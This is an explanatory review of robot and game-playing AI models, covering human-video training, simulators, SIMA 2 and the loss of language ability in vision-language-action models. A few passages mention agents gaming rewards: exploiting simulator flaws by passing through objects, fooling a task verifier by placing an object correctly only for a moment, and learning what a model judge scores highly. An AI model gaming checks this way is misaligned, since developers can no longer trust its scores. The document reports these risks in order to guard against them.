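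More human video raised success rates in NVIDIA's tests of 72 tasks on a robot called Dexter, according to the Russian-language article *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026). As the company increased the share of human video from 0 to 100 percent, success rose from 50 to 70 percent on the real robot and from 64 to 77 percent in a video simulation.

NVIDIA's best-known result for GR00T 2 is less informative. On 50 tasks that the robot had not practised, the model succeeded 40 percent of the time without a demonstration, 71 percent with one demonstration per task and 95 percent with five. But as Infobae points out, NVIDIA had picked the 50 from tasks on which the model already exceeded 80 percent after five demonstrations, so the 95 percent is partly a result of the selection. The model still needed little robot data to improve from 40 percent, since five demonstrations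 of a task took less than three minutes in total.

GR00T 2, which NVIDIA calls a world-action model, also departs from the usual VLA design. It predicts the next few seconds of video together with the movements that would produce them. The prediction part can be trained on any video, even without recorded movements. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), a survey, describes several variants of this approach. GR-2 first learns to generate internet video, then learns video and actions together from robot recordings. LaWAM predicts a compact representation of the next visual goal instead of full images. Dyna Robotics trained versions of DYNA-2 on between 1,000 and 1 million hours of human video, and reports evidence that the benefit of this training carries over to robots because of video prediction.

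For long tasks, NVIDIA combines GR00T 2 with a separate reasoning model that divides the work into steps and checks progress. Together they assembled a toy plane, tractor and car in 97 or 98 of 100 attempts, compared with 71 to 84 for GR00T 2 alone. The reasoning model is slow, and in a waste-sorting test the robot waited more than seven seconds on average between decisions. If other developers use the same arrangement, the part that moves the robot will only need enough language to follow short instructions, so it would matter little if that part lost much of its knowledge of mathematics and history.

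### Whether language knowledge helps a robot act

RT-2's success with icons it knew only from the web was early evidence that it does. In a more controlled test, the Qwen-VLA team trained one version of the model on action data alone and another with image-text data mixed in. The two did about equally well on two simpler benchmarks, but the mixed version succeeded more often on kitchen tasks for a simulated humanoid (56.0 percent versus 51.1 percent) and on two-armed tasks (86.4 percent versus 81.8 percent). *Qwen-VLA* attributes the gains to better recognition of objects and better understanding of complex instructions.

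Both versions began as the same pretrained VLM, so the experiment measures the benefit of continuing to train on images and text during robot training, not the benefit of having learned language in the first place. The added data consisted of images with text and included object-locating tasks, so visual training may explain much of the gain. A third version trained on action data and plain text would have helped to separate the effect of language from that of visual training.

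Embodied pretraining made a much bigger difference. On a real two-armed robot, a version trained on Qwen-VLA's large mixture averaged 83.6 percent on familiar tasks, compared with 48.5 percent for a version without that training. With unfamiliar objects, positions, backgrounds or instructions, the averages were 76.9 and 36.2 percent. These tasks differ from those in the image-text comparison, so the gains are only roughly comparable.

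Language can also help while the robot is working. π0.7 failed to load a sweet potato into an air fryer on its own, but succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. Physical Intelligence says it found only two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, plus some from a public dataset, and presents the result as a new combination of known skills. The Decoder found a recording in the public data of an arm opening an air fryer drawer and putting a bottle inside, which is close to the same task. The company concedes that with so much training data it can hardly be certain which tasks are new. The benefit of the spoken instructions is clearer, because the model failed without them.

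However, knowledge from the web was not enough to let a model learn from videos of people. In *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) recorded people doing four household tasks with cameras on their heads and wrists, for three to five hours per task. They converted the hand movements into the format they used for robots and fine-tuned π0.5 on an even mixture of human and robot recordings. Each task included something that appeared only in the human video. For example, the robot only put eggs into cartons, while the people sorted them by colour.

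| Task | New element in the human video | Robot data only | Human video added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting eggs | Sorting by colour | 57% | 78% |
| Tidying a spice rack | Unseen home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser | Unseen home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table | New objects | 53% | 63% |

The researchers then repeated the experiment, starting from models with different amounts of robot training. A VLM with no robot training gained nothing from the human video, and neither did a model that had seen a quarter of the available combinations of scenes and tasks. Substantial gains appeared at three-quarters, and they were larger when the earlier training included other types of robot. The VLM could presumably already tell eggs of different colours apart, so poor recognition probably doesn't explain why it gained nothing.

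Kareer and colleagues suggest that varied robot training teaches a model to represent human and robot movements in similar ways. In their plots of the backbone's internal representations, human and robot recordings formed separate groups in the untrained VLM and overlapped more as the training became more varied. That fits their explanation, but it doesn't show that the overlap caused the improvement. The models with less varied training were presumably also trained on fewer recordings, so quantity may account for part of the effect. They also added human video only at the end, a few hours per task. The same threshold may not apply to NVIDIA and Dyna, which use hundreds of thousands of hours from the start.

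The human video improved both the written subtasks and the movements. For the spice rack and the dresser, the researchers also tried using the video to train only one of these. When they used it only for movements, the model kept writing "pick up spice bottle" long after the robot had done so. When they used it only for subtasks, the instructions were right but the robot sometimes picked up bottles that were already on the tray, so better language alone did not fix the movements.

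*LAP* also tests what language contributes, but does so by changing the format in which the backbone learns actions. Zha and colleagues compared their movement phrases with three alternatives, using the same network design and robot data. One backbone learned FAST tokens, another learned actions written as plain digits, and a third had no action training, so only the action expert learned actions. They then tested the models on three robots absent from the training data, with two tasks per robot and 20 attempts per task.

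The model trained on phrases succeeded in more than half of its attempts on the unfamiliar robots, about twice the rate of the best alternative. Several publicly released VLAs never succeeded. On a familiar type of robot, its lead over the FAST version was smaller, at about 15 points. It also adapted quickly with further training, reaching 78 percent on a standard simulated benchmark after one pass through the new data and 96.8 percent within six.

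These results are plausibly due to the backbone building on words it already knew. But digits are also text, and the model trained on them learned to make only tiny movements and nearly always failed. The phrases differ from the alternatives in more than wording. Each one reduces a stretch of movement to a single displacement, rounded to a whole number, and half of them describe it relative to the gripper instead of the robot's base. That is easier to learn, and more general, than every small motion of the arm. Training a backbone on equally coarse bin numbers would show how much the wording contributes, but Zha and colleagues did not do this.

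## Training agents in virtual worlds, and the effect on mathematics, science and code

Robot recordings are slow to collect, and a model that only copies them gets no feedback on its own actions. In a simulator, an agent can try its own actions and fail thousands of times without breaking anything. SIMA 2, Google DeepMind's game-playing agent, learned in simulated worlds, first from recordings of people and then from its own play. Its developers also tested it on mathematics, science and programming, and its scores fell in all three.

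### Why developers use simulators

If a real robot breaks a cup while practising putting it on a shelf, someone has to clean up and set out a new one. A simulator restores the starting position at once, and developers can run many copies of it in parallel. It can also supply the rewards that reinforcement learning (RL) needs, because a program can look up the cup's exact position instead of estimating it from a camera image.

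However, the rewards are only as good as the simulation. Einsia AI (2026), which released a large set of simulated robot tasks in November, warns that agents may exploit flaws, for example by passing through an object to earn a reward without doing the task. TechRadar's *Google says its new Genie 4 model is a 'key stepping stone'* points out that even without exploiting flaws, an agent trained on bad physics may become very good at solving problems that don't exist outside the simulation.

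Developers use four main kinds of simulator, including household simulators and physics simulators for robot arms. Household simulators track every object in a set of rooms, which makes it simple to check whether an agent has succeeded. Xiang and colleagues used one to produce written accounts of chores. Physics simulators calculate contact, friction and weight in more detail, because a gripper that closes at a slightly wrong angle will drop a cup.

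Commercial games offer large, varied, ready-made worlds but rarely expose their internal records, so SIMA Team often had to detect success with software that reads the text on the screen. Where that was impossible, they asked five people to judge each attempt from a video.

An AI model generates the newest kind of virtual world as the agent moves through it. Such a world may have no list of objects to check, so another model has to assess from the video whether the agent succeeded.

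### Ten thousand tasks from robot video

People used to build most tasks for robot-arm simulators by hand, which limited benchmarks to a few hundred tasks. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *RoboUniverse-10K* and produced 10,807 tasks, 4,132 for one arm and 6,675 for two.

The process starts with a video of a real robot doing something, such as fitting a lid on a cup. An AI coding agent writes down the goal, outlines the objects in the video and estimates how far away they are. It then rebuilds the scene from a library of objects and sets properties such as mass and friction. It also writes one program that solves the task and another, called the verifier, that checks whether an attempt has succeeded. A separate agent compares the simulation with the video and looks for ways to fool the verifier, such as putting an object in the right place only for a moment. Tasks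 that fail these checks go back for revision.

An agent attempting one of the finished tasks receives camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, but not the positions of the objects. It gets one attempt and is not told how much progress it is making. It acts by writing and running Python programs that move the robot's arm. The simulation is easier than reality in one respect, because time stops while the agent thinks.

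Liu and colleagues tested 11 models on 500 tasks they had kept out of training. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on 85.8 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 76.8 percent, though neither had practised on the training tasks. Two other OpenAI models succeeded on about half, and the remaining seven on no more than 10 percent.

The failures had more to do with handling objects than with understanding instructions. Einsia AI reports that the weaker models averaged 32.1 percent on tasks such as pushing and pressing but only 2.7 percent on tasks that required a grasp. Among the leading models, about 80 percent of failures came after the robot had touched the object. When these models failed to fit the cup's lid, they left it an average of 6 millimetres out of place, while the task allowed 2 millimetres.

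The researchers then trained an open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on about 17,000 recordings of GPT-6 Astra attempting the training tasks. Qwen's success rate rose from 0.8 to 21.2 percent overall, and from 2.0 to 40.5 percent on tasks for one arm. This was behaviour cloning, although the environments are also suitable for RL.

The training changed the whole language part of the model and left the vision part frozen. Einsia AI's announcement gives results only for robot tasks. Testing the model's language ability would be informative, because programs and written reasoning are much closer than key presses to what the model produced before this training.

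### Worlds generated by a model

Google DeepMind's Genie 3 is a world model, a model that predicts what an agent will observe next from its past observations and actions. It turns a written description into a world that a person or an agent can explore (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). It generates 24 frames a second, each based on the description, the earlier frames and the latest action. If the agent turns away from a tree and then looks back, the model has to reconstruct the tree from earlier frames.

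Genie 3's worlds stayed largely consistent for a few minutes, with a visual memory of about one minute. A user could type in a change of weather or a new character, which lets developers expose an agent to unexpected events. But the agent could do little except move around, and Genie 3 simulated several independent agents together poorly. It also was not given the agent's goal, so any reward had to come from elsewhere.

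Hadsell, Rivas and Qi (2026) presented Google's new world model on 27 October in *Genie 4*. It has sound, better physics and more natural human movement than its predecessor. Scenes now stay consistent for up to two minutes, according to The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans*, although TechRadar notes that details still drift and objects sometimes vanish. Google opened the model to subscribers of its most expensive AI plan on 18 November (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). These worlds may be good enough for practising how to find a landmark, but a robot that has to remember where it left a cup ten minutes ago would need a world that stays consistent for longer.

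### How SIMA 2 learned to play

The SIMA Team announced SIMA 2 in November 2025 and published the paper in December. The agent is a version of Gemini Flash-Lite, a small model that the team chose because a larger one would respond too slowly for live play. Its only information about the game's state is the video frames. It writes its actions as text in a fixed format, and software converts them into mouse movements, clicks and presses of any of 96 keys.

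The agent trained in three research environments and seven commercial games, including *No Man's Sky*, *Valheim* and *Goat Simulator 3*. In the supervised stage, it learned from a mixture of three kinds of data:

- **Human gameplay.** Some people played freely and described their actions afterwards. Others worked in pairs, with one giving instructions and the other carrying them out, so that the words came before the actions they described.
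- **Bridge data.** Recordings of human play don't include the player's reasoning, so Gemini Pro, a larger model, added reasoning and dialogue to a fairly small number of good examples.
- **Gemini's pretraining data.** This material had nothing to do with the games. SIMA Team found it crucial for preserving the model's abilities in vision, dialogue and reasoning.

The bridge data were meant to connect what the agent says with what it does. When a user told the trained agent to go to "the house colored like a ripe tomato", it reasoned that this meant the red house down the street and walked there.

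Mixing in the pretraining data is a form of co-training, a common way to limit forgetting. But *SIMA 2* does not give the proportions of the mixture or any scores for an agent trained without the pretraining data, so readers cannot check how much the mixing helped.

RL came next. Each task consisted of a saved game position, an instruction and a way to check the result. The agent earned a reward for completing the task or for correctly answering a question about the game world. Contractors suggested most of the tasks, and the team removed those that a person could not finish in the time allowed.

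In the environments it had trained in, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and nearly as often as experienced human players. The human players faced strict time limits, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. SIMA 2 was weakest at combat. In *Valheim*, for example, a deer can run off before the agent reacts.

### Unfamiliar games and languages

SIMA Team also tested SIMA 2 in two games that they had left out of training, *Minecraft* and the Viking survival game *ASKA*. SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points in each. In *Minecraft*, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, compared with two for SIMA 1.

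People who had never played *Minecraft* or *ASKA* succeeded at their first attempt on about 19 percent of a selection of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32 percent of the *ASKA* tasks. SIMA Team warn against reading much into the comparison, because people mostly failed by running out of time, while the agent failed by exploring badly. *ASKA* is the better test of unfamiliar situations because it became available only in June 2024, whereas the web has many *Minecraft* guides and videos that Gemini may have learned from.

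The agent could also follow instructions in French, German and Mandarin, although all its gameplay instructions were in English. Given emojis of an axe and a tree, it chopped down a tree. It had evidently connected actions learned through English to Gemini's existing knowledge of other languages. Gemini's language ability clearly helped the agent act, so some of that ability survived the training. But the paper gives these only as examples, without success rates, so we can't tell whether the agent understands French as well as Gemini did before the training.

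### Whether a model needs training to act

SIMA Team gave the same game tasks to ordinary Gemini models and put considerable effort into finding prompts that worked. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2 percent of the tasks and Pro on 7.0 percent. The team concluded that pretraining on text and images does not produce the ability to act competently in such worlds, and that developers have to train it explicitly.

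A year later, that conclusion looks too broad. Frontier models now complete most of the RoboUniverse tasks without practising on them. Engadget's *Google Gemini 4 agents just beat Minecraft with no human intervention* describes how four Gemini 4 agents finished *Minecraft* in October 2026 by killing its final boss, a dragon. They took about 27 hours, wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

But these agents didn't play the way SIMA 2 does. The *Minecraft* agents controlled their characters through a software library, and the RoboUniverse robots could wait while the model wrote its next program. Julian Togelius, a games researcher at New York University, called playing in real time from visual input alone "hard mode" in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*. Both the models and the controls they use have changed since SIMA Team's test, so the newer results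 don't show how well an untrained Gemini 4 would do with a keyboard and mouse.

They do suggest a way to avoid the loss of language ability. If a model can do a job by writing programs, its developers don't need to give it embodied training, which may weaken its mathematics or science. Only tasks that demand fast reactions or fine control would then require that training.

### Practice without human players

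SIMA Team also let the agent practise in *ASKA* without any recordings of people playing it. A Gemini model watched a video of each attempt and scored it from 0 to 100, counting 50 or more as success. The agent then trained on its own scored attempts. At first it succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds it succeeded on all of them. Its average score also rose above that of experienced human players.

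The same Gemini scoring system provided both the training signal and the final marks, so part of the improvement may come from learning what that system scores highly. A separate trial, in which a person guided an agent through a new game, is more convincing. The agent came from a fuller version of the experiment in which Gemini also chose the tasks. It built a shelter within an hour, getting much further than the original SIMA 2.

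The team repeated the experiment in worlds generated by Genie 3. The agent practised finding things in urban scenes, such as a lollipop in a candy store, and then did better on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised. These were mainly navigation tasks, and Genie 3 allows few other actions. The paper does not report language tests for any of the agents that trained on their own attempts.

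### Scores on mathematics, science and code

SIMA Team tested the main agent on three text benchmarks. LiveCodeBench tests programming, AIME is an American mathematics competition for school students, and GPQA Diamond consists of science questions that are hard to answer even with a search engine. The table gives the relative change from a Gemini model without SIMA training.

| Benchmark | After supervised training | After supervised training and RL |
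|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (code) | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| AIME (mathematics) | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | −16.3% | −19.5% |

*SIMA 2* describes this as "only a minor regression" and concludes that an agent can act fluently in 3D worlds without sacrificing its ability to reason. "Minor" fairly describes the 4 percent drop in code, but it is hard to apply to mathematics, where the model lost a quarter of its score in the first stage, or to science, where it ended up losing almost a fifth. The team was comparing SIMA 2 with some robot models that lose the ability to hold a conversation when trained only on action data, and SIMA 2 clearly kept that ability.

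The 19.5 percent relative fall on GPQA Diamond makes the science result look milder than it is, because each question has four options and guessing alone would score 25 percent. The paper doesn't give the original model's score, but if it was 65 percent, the fall would take it to about 52 percent and remove nearly a third of its lead over guessing.

SIMA Team also say that RL caused no significant further regression. That is true of the average loss, which fell from 15.3 percent to 14.4 percent. But the loss in code doubled and the loss in science grew, while the loss in mathematics shrank by about two-fifths.

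Perhaps RL, which rewards correct results, restored a habit of careful reasoning that copying key presses had weakened, and competition mathematics benefited most. The result could also be due to chance, because an AIME paper has only 15 questions and a few answers can change the score a lot. *SIMA 2* reports neither error margins nor how many times the team ran each test, so either explanation is possible.

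SIMA 2 can partly make up for its losses by working with a stronger model. In one setup, an unmodified Gemini Pro reviews the recent video at intervals and sends SIMA 2 written instructions. Together they built a campfire by following a diagram, and when a user told them to do the opposite of every later command, they did. The part that acts then needs less language ability, as with NVIDIA's separate reasoning model for robots.

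### What caused the losses

SIMA Team compared scores only before and after training. The most useful missing control would be a copy of Flash-Lite given the same amount of training on ordinary text and images. If that copy's mathematics score also fell by a quarter, little of the loss would be due to games.

This control matters more because SIMA 2 started from what the paper calls a "pretrained" checkpoint, or saved version of the model. After pretraining, developers usually train a model further in mathematics, code and following instructions. The paper doesn't say whether the checkpoint or the Gemini model used for comparison had received that training. If only the comparison model had, part of the gap would exist because SIMA 2 never received the training, rather than because it lost knowledge.

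SIMA 2 spent much of its training producing short, rigidly formatted commands, and that alone might make a model worse at long mathematical arguments. Researchers could test this by training an agent on a text version of the games, with the same commands, and checking whether it got worse at mathematics.

The remaining control is a passive copy trained on recordings of the agent's own play. Comparing the two columns of the table can't replace this control. When the agent began to control its own experience in the RL stage, it also received new tasks, rewards and additional training, any of which could have changed its scores.

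*From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026), published in August 2026, sets out Google DeepMind's plans for research in games and still presents SIMA 2 as the company's general game-playing agent. It reports no new language scores. The plans centre on *EVE Online*, a space game in which thousands of players have shared one universe since 2003, and begin with an offline copy of the game. One ability the researchers hope to develop there is learning new skills without forgetting old ones.

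## How robot training erodes language ability

SIMA 2, which trained on Gemini's pretraining data as well as game recordings, got worse at mathematics, science and code but could still hold a conversation. Models that train on robot data alone often lose far more. Some can no longer answer questions at all, though they sometimes retain the knowledge needed to do so.

### Two kinds of forgetting

Researchers use "catastrophic forgetting" for both the loss of earlier robot skills and the loss of language ability and general knowledge. For example, a robot that learns to open drawers may get worse at stacking cups, and its backbone may also get worse at explaining what a cup is for. Either loss can occur without the other.

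Large pretrained VLAs are fairly resistant to losing skills. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), Huihan Liu and colleagues taught sets of ten simulated tasks, one task at a time, to NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 and Physical Intelligence's π0. While learning each new task, the models also practised on a sample of recordings from the earlier ones, a method called experience replay. When the sample was about a fifth of the old data, success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 2.7 points for GR00T and rose by 1.6 points for π0. Small policies trained from scratch lost 13 to 25 points.

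Without replay, the resistance to forgetting disappeared. On one set of tasks, GR00T's success on earlier tasks fell by 75 points. Replay with a very small sample also led to heavy losses, but π0 could then relearn a lost skill in 6 to 11 percent of the original training steps. On three of the four sets of tasks, a small policy needed more steps to relearn a skill than to learn it the first time. When Huihan Liu and colleagues swapped parts between earlier and later versions of π0, they found that changes to the backbone did more damage than changes to the part that produces movements.

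They did not test language. But training on robot data alone amounts to training without replay for language ability, because the data includes none of the model's earlier training text.

### Why action data overwrite language

A VLM is first trained on web data, which contain essays, questions and captions about almost anything. Robot datasets instead contain long runs of similar camera images, short commands and many numbers. A model can learn to predict those numbers without using most of what it learned from web data.

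The action loss then changes weights in the backbone that also help to produce text. After each batch of examples, the training program calculates the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each weight to reduce the loss. This gradient reaches the backbone unless developers block it.

When a model is trained only on action data, its loss has no term for text, so training doesn't correct changes to the weights that harm its language. The model could lose the ability to write a sentence without any increase in its loss. Qwen-VLA's loss includes a term for text, which increases if the model's text gets worse.

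Suppose a model has a single weight, w, with a text loss of (w − 1)² and an action loss of (w − 3)². Pretraining on text leaves w at 1. Robot training moves it to 3, which reduces the action loss from 4 to 0 but raises the text loss from 0 to 4. Training on the sum of the two losses would leave w at 2, where each loss is 1, so the model would forget less but control the robot less well. Real models have billions of weights, so they may find settings that suit both tasks.

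There is less direct evidence for this mechanism than for the loss itself. Yu, Lian and colleagues (2026) state in *TwinBrainVLA* that learning to control a robot overwrites the features that VLMs use to answer questions, but their evidence is a fall in test scores. Robot training may also damage vision. *MAPS* (2025) describes earlier work that traced poor generalisation to a VLA's vision encoder, which had lost much of its information about depth. Most tests of robot models use questions about images, so a model that sees less well will score lower even if its language is intact.

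The studies below also lack a control model trained on equally repetitive data that contains no robot actions, such as long tables of prices, so some of the loss in language ability may come from training on narrow data of any kind.

### Why some models score zero

After training Qwen3-VL-4B on robot recordings alone, Yu and colleagues tested it on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object appears in an image. Its score fell from 88.87 to 0.04 percent. Guessing would have earned about 50 percent, so the model had almost certainly stopped answering "yes" or "no", which makes the score a poor measure of how much it still knew. Mixing in an equal amount of image-text data did not prevent a steep decline.

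Other VLAs show similar drops on questions that need a written answer. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues, 2026) reports that PaliGemma scores 53.8 on a standard test of questions about images, while two robot models built from it, π0-FAST and π0.5, score 9.9 and 8.2. The result for π0.5 is surprising because its developers used co-training. *Actions as Language* (2025) also reports low scores for π0.5.

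### Spurious forgetting and task interference

*ChatVLA* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) studied what happens to the language ability that goes missing in robot training. The researchers trained a robot model built on Qwen2-VL in three ways and tested each version on six question-answering benchmarks and five real robot tasks.

- **Robot recordings alone.** The model scored zero on every benchmark and produced only murmuring when asked a question.
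- **Robot recordings with written reasoning.** The reasoning followed a fixed template, but the model regained some ability to answer questions. It also did better on the robot tasks than the first version.
- **Robot recordings and image-text data, in a ratio of 3 to 1.** This version kept the most question-answering ability, but its success on the robot tasks dropped sharply.

Zhou and colleagues propose two explanations. In spurious forgetting, the model keeps its knowledge, but robot training breaks the link between what it sees and what it writes. In task interference, control and question answering compete for the same weights, as they do in the one-weight model.

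The evidence for spurious forgetting comes from the second version. Template sentences about robot tasks could hardly have taught it to answer general questions, so it must have kept some knowledge from before. But those sentences were in the data during robot training, so they may have prevented the knowledge from being lost rather than brought it back. A cleaner test would train the version that scored zero briefly on writing, then check whether it can answer general questions again.

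The evidence for interference is that adding image-text data to the training mix lowered robot success. That result may depend on how the model was trained, since Qwen-VLA did as well or better with such data.

The paper's own model, also called ChatVLA, addresses each problem separately. It first learns robot control from recordings that include reasoning, then trains on a mixture of robot and image-text data. To reduce interference, it has two sets of feed-forward layers, one for control and one for answering questions. The instructions at the start of the input determine which set the model uses. Both tasks share the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of the input.

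| Benchmark | Qwen2-VL, before robot training | DiffusionVLA, with template reasoning | ChatVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU (questions from many academic subjects) | 41.1 | 17.2 | 37.4 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 74.7 | 43.1 | 67.6 |
| TextVQA (reading text in images) | 79.7 | 7.5 | 71.2 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 73.5 | 17.2 | 59.9 |

OpenVLA, a well-known robot model, scored zero on all of these despite having 7 billion parameters to ChatVLA's 2 billion. ChatVLA also succeeded in 55 of 107 attempts at varied real tasks, compared with 20 for OpenVLA.

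ChatVLA kept most of its source model's ability, but much of that knowledge may have survived because the developers kept it in separate layers. Only the control layers were active during the first stage of training, so the layers for answering questions never trained on robot data alone. The result therefore doesn't prove that knowledge can survive in weights that robot training changes. The developers' published comparisons vary the image-text data but not the separate layers, so they don't show which of the two helped more.

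ChatVLA still fell behind its source model, mainly in art theory, laboratory medicine, pharmacy, literature and psychology. *ChatVLA* notes that the model's image-text data lacked expert knowledge in those fields. More image-text data did not consistently help. Doubling its share of the mixture from 25 to 50 percent lowered the MMMU score from 37.4 to 36.1 but raised the ChartQA score from 59.9 to 62.6.

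### Whether larger models forget less

The best-known evidence that size protects language ability comes from *PaLM-E* (2023). Google researchers attached a vision encoder to PaLM, a language model, and trained the combined model to answer questions about images and plan tasks for robots. They trained three sizes and compared each with the PaLM model it was built from on 21 text benchmarks.

| Size of PaLM-E | Language generation | Language understanding |
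|---|---|---|
| 12 billion parameters | 32.4 to 4.1 (−87.3%) | 64.7 to 55.0 (−15.0%) |
| 84 billion | 47.8 to 18.4 (−61.6%) | 72.3 to 69.2 (−4.3%) |
| 562 billion | 53.8 to 51.7 (−3.9%) | 78.2 to 78.5 (+0.4%) |

The two larger versions used the same vision encoder, so the difference between them most likely comes from the size of the language model. The 87 percent figure is based on only the four of the 21 benchmarks that measured generation: three sets of factual questions and a test of predicting the last word of a passage. In the smallest version, the score for predicting last words fell from 57.8 to 1.4. Training on captions and short answers may have changed how the model responded to an unfinished passage, since it seems unlikely to have forgotten that much English. It kept much more of its score on the 17 understanding benchmarks, most of which let a model choose between given options.

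PaLM-E also provides little evidence about how learning to move affects language ability. Robot data made up only 8.9 percent of its training mixture, and most of the rest was images with text. The robot examples taught it to write plans, with steps such as "Find a sponge", while separate policies moved the robot. Without a version trained on the same mixture minus the robot data, nobody can tell how much of the language loss came from that data.

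Scale may still protect a model's language ability, but most robot developers can't make much use of it because robots need quick responses. The VLAs in these studies mostly have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and PaLM-E suggests that models of this size are vulnerable. The contrast between OpenVLA and the smaller ChatVLA shows that at such sizes the training recipe can matter more than the number of parameters. PaLM-E did not test whether a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would keep its language ability while learning low-level movements.

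### Losses from driving data

Researchers have seen the same kind of loss in models for self-driving cars. In *Towards Zero-Shot Transfer Across Embodiments For Driving VLAs*, Azevedo, Sabatini and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 3.5 2B to plan a car's route from camera images. They took two precautions that should limit forgetting. The model wrote its route as text coordinates, and they trained it with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

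On nuScenes-QA, which asks for one-word answers about driving scenes, the original model got 29.2 percent right. After training on one driving dataset it got 11.1 percent, and after training on two it got 7.0 percent, which is 76 percent below the original score. The second dataset added both new camera positions and more training, so either could explain the further drop. The model may also have learned to reply with coordinates.

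When Azevedo and colleagues added training questions from nuScenes-QA, which made up about 10 percent of the examples, accuracy rose to 60.2 percent, twice the original score. But the model had now been trained on the exact format of the test, and the higher score doesn't show that it recovered knowledge outside driving.

They suggest that losing language ability may also have made the model drive slightly worse. The average error at the end of its planned route rose from 5.95 to 6.02 when they added the second driving dataset, and fell to 5.85 when they included the questions. These differences are under 3 percent, and the questions also brought in new images, so the evidence for a link is weak.

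### Answering with a cube

A written test cannot distinguish a robot model that has lost its knowledge from one that no longer produces text. *Does VLA Even Know the Basics?* (Kachaev, Moskalenko and colleagues, 2026) therefore has the robots answer by moving. Its benchmark, Act2Answer, places two pictures on a simulated table and gives a robot arm an instruction such as "Put the cube on the picture of sheep". The answer counts as correct if the cube ends up on or close to the right picture.

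The 1,720 questions cover 12 categories and come from five existing benchmarks for VLMs. Each robot model gets every question twice, with the pictures swapped the second time, so a model that always chose the left picture would score 50 percent. In most categories, a score must differ from 50 percent by about 6 points to be distinguishable from chance.

Kachaev and colleagues studied seven VLAs and nine VLMs. The VLMs saw the same scene but answered in text by naming the side. OpenVLA's developers started from one of these VLMs, Prismatic. The table shows percentage scores for Prismatic and six of the VLAs. The seventh, SmolVLA, appears only in the tests of internal layers described below.

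| Category | Prismatic (text) | OpenVLA | π0 | SpatialVLA | InternVLA-M1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | Magma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 96 | 89 | 86 | 87 | 90 | 91 | 89 |
| Shape | 85 | 64 | 49 | 83 | 66 | 82 | 81 |
| Emotion | 82 | 48 | 51 | 47 | 53 | 63 | 72 |
| Attribute | 59 | 51 | 50 | 48 | 49 | 52 | 63 |
| State | 61 | 49 | 48 | 50 | 53 | 50 | 59 |
| Symmetry | 67 | 45 | 46 | 45 | 43 | 58 | 37 |
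| Counting | 52 | 48 | 50 | 52 | 48 | 48 | 51 |
| Telling the time | 96 | 49 | 48 | 46 | 49 | 52 | 77 |
| Public signs | 75 | 49 | 46 | 51 | 54 | 64 | 88 |
| Traffic signs | 76 | 46 | 48 | 57 | 53 | 57 | 80 |
| Celebrities | 99 | 50 | 38 | 55 | 52 | 68 | 94 |
| Living things | 82 | 52 | 45 | 49 | 58 | 56 | 77 |
| Average | 78 | 53 | 50 | 56 | 56 | 62 | 72 |

All six VLAs did well on colour, so they could generally follow the instruction and put the cube on the target they selected. Most were near chance when the answer depended on more than colour or shape. OpenVLA couldn't pick out a named celebrity or read a clock, while Prismatic was right more than 95 percent of the time on both. The counting results are less informative, because Prismatic also scored near chance and the best VLM managed only 65 percent.

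Some of the scores near 50 reflect a strong preference for one side. On symmetry, SpatialVLA scored 90 percent with the pictures in one arrangement and 0 percent in the other, so it went to the same side almost every time. Changing the lighting and the size of the pictures altered some scores but not the broad pattern.

The average gap of 24 points between Prismatic and OpenVLA does not measure forgetting alone, because Prismatic answered in text and OpenVLA answered with a robot arm. OpenVLA may have failed some tasks because it never learned to use the relevant knowledge when moving. The comparison cannot show how much π0 forgot, because its source model, PaliGemma, scored at chance in every category of the text test. On colour, PaliGemma scored 47 percent and π0 scored 86. PaliGemma can presumably recognise colours but had trouble with the question format.

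Training on image-text data alongside robot data seems to help. Magma, Xiaomi-Robotics-0 and InternVLA-M1 were trained this way, while the other three models in the table learned mainly or entirely from robot data at that stage. But the first group's advantage comes mostly from Magma and, to a lesser extent, Xiaomi-Robotics-0. InternVLA-M1 did no better on average than SpatialVLA. The models also differ in their backbones and robot data, so the comparison can't establish that the image-text data caused the advantage.

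Further robot training made OpenVLA slightly worse. Its average score fell from 53 to 47 percent after it learned to copy a small set of pick-and-place demonstrations. After reinforcement learning on similar tasks, the score was 52 percent. Copying may do more damage than learning from rewards, but the difference is small and comes from one model. SIMA 2's mathematics scores are weak evidence of the same pattern.

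### Knowledge lost and knowledge unused

Kachaev and colleagues also tested whether the robot models' internal activity contained the answers. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that take the activity of one network layer as input, to predict which picture was correct in categories such as emotion, attribute, state and counting. Probes of the backbone's middle layers often did better than chance, but accuracy fell towards the layers that produce the action, in many cases almost to chance.

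To compare models, they calculated how much of the signal reached the part that produces movements:

share reaching the action part = (best probe accuracy there − 50) ÷ (best probe accuracy in the backbone − 50).

For π0, the best accuracies were 55.4 percent in the action part and 65.0 percent in the backbone. These are 5.4 and 15.0 points above 50 percent, so the share was 5.4 ÷ 15.0, or 36 percent. The share was 77 percent for OpenVLA and 87 percent for Magma, which did best with the cube.

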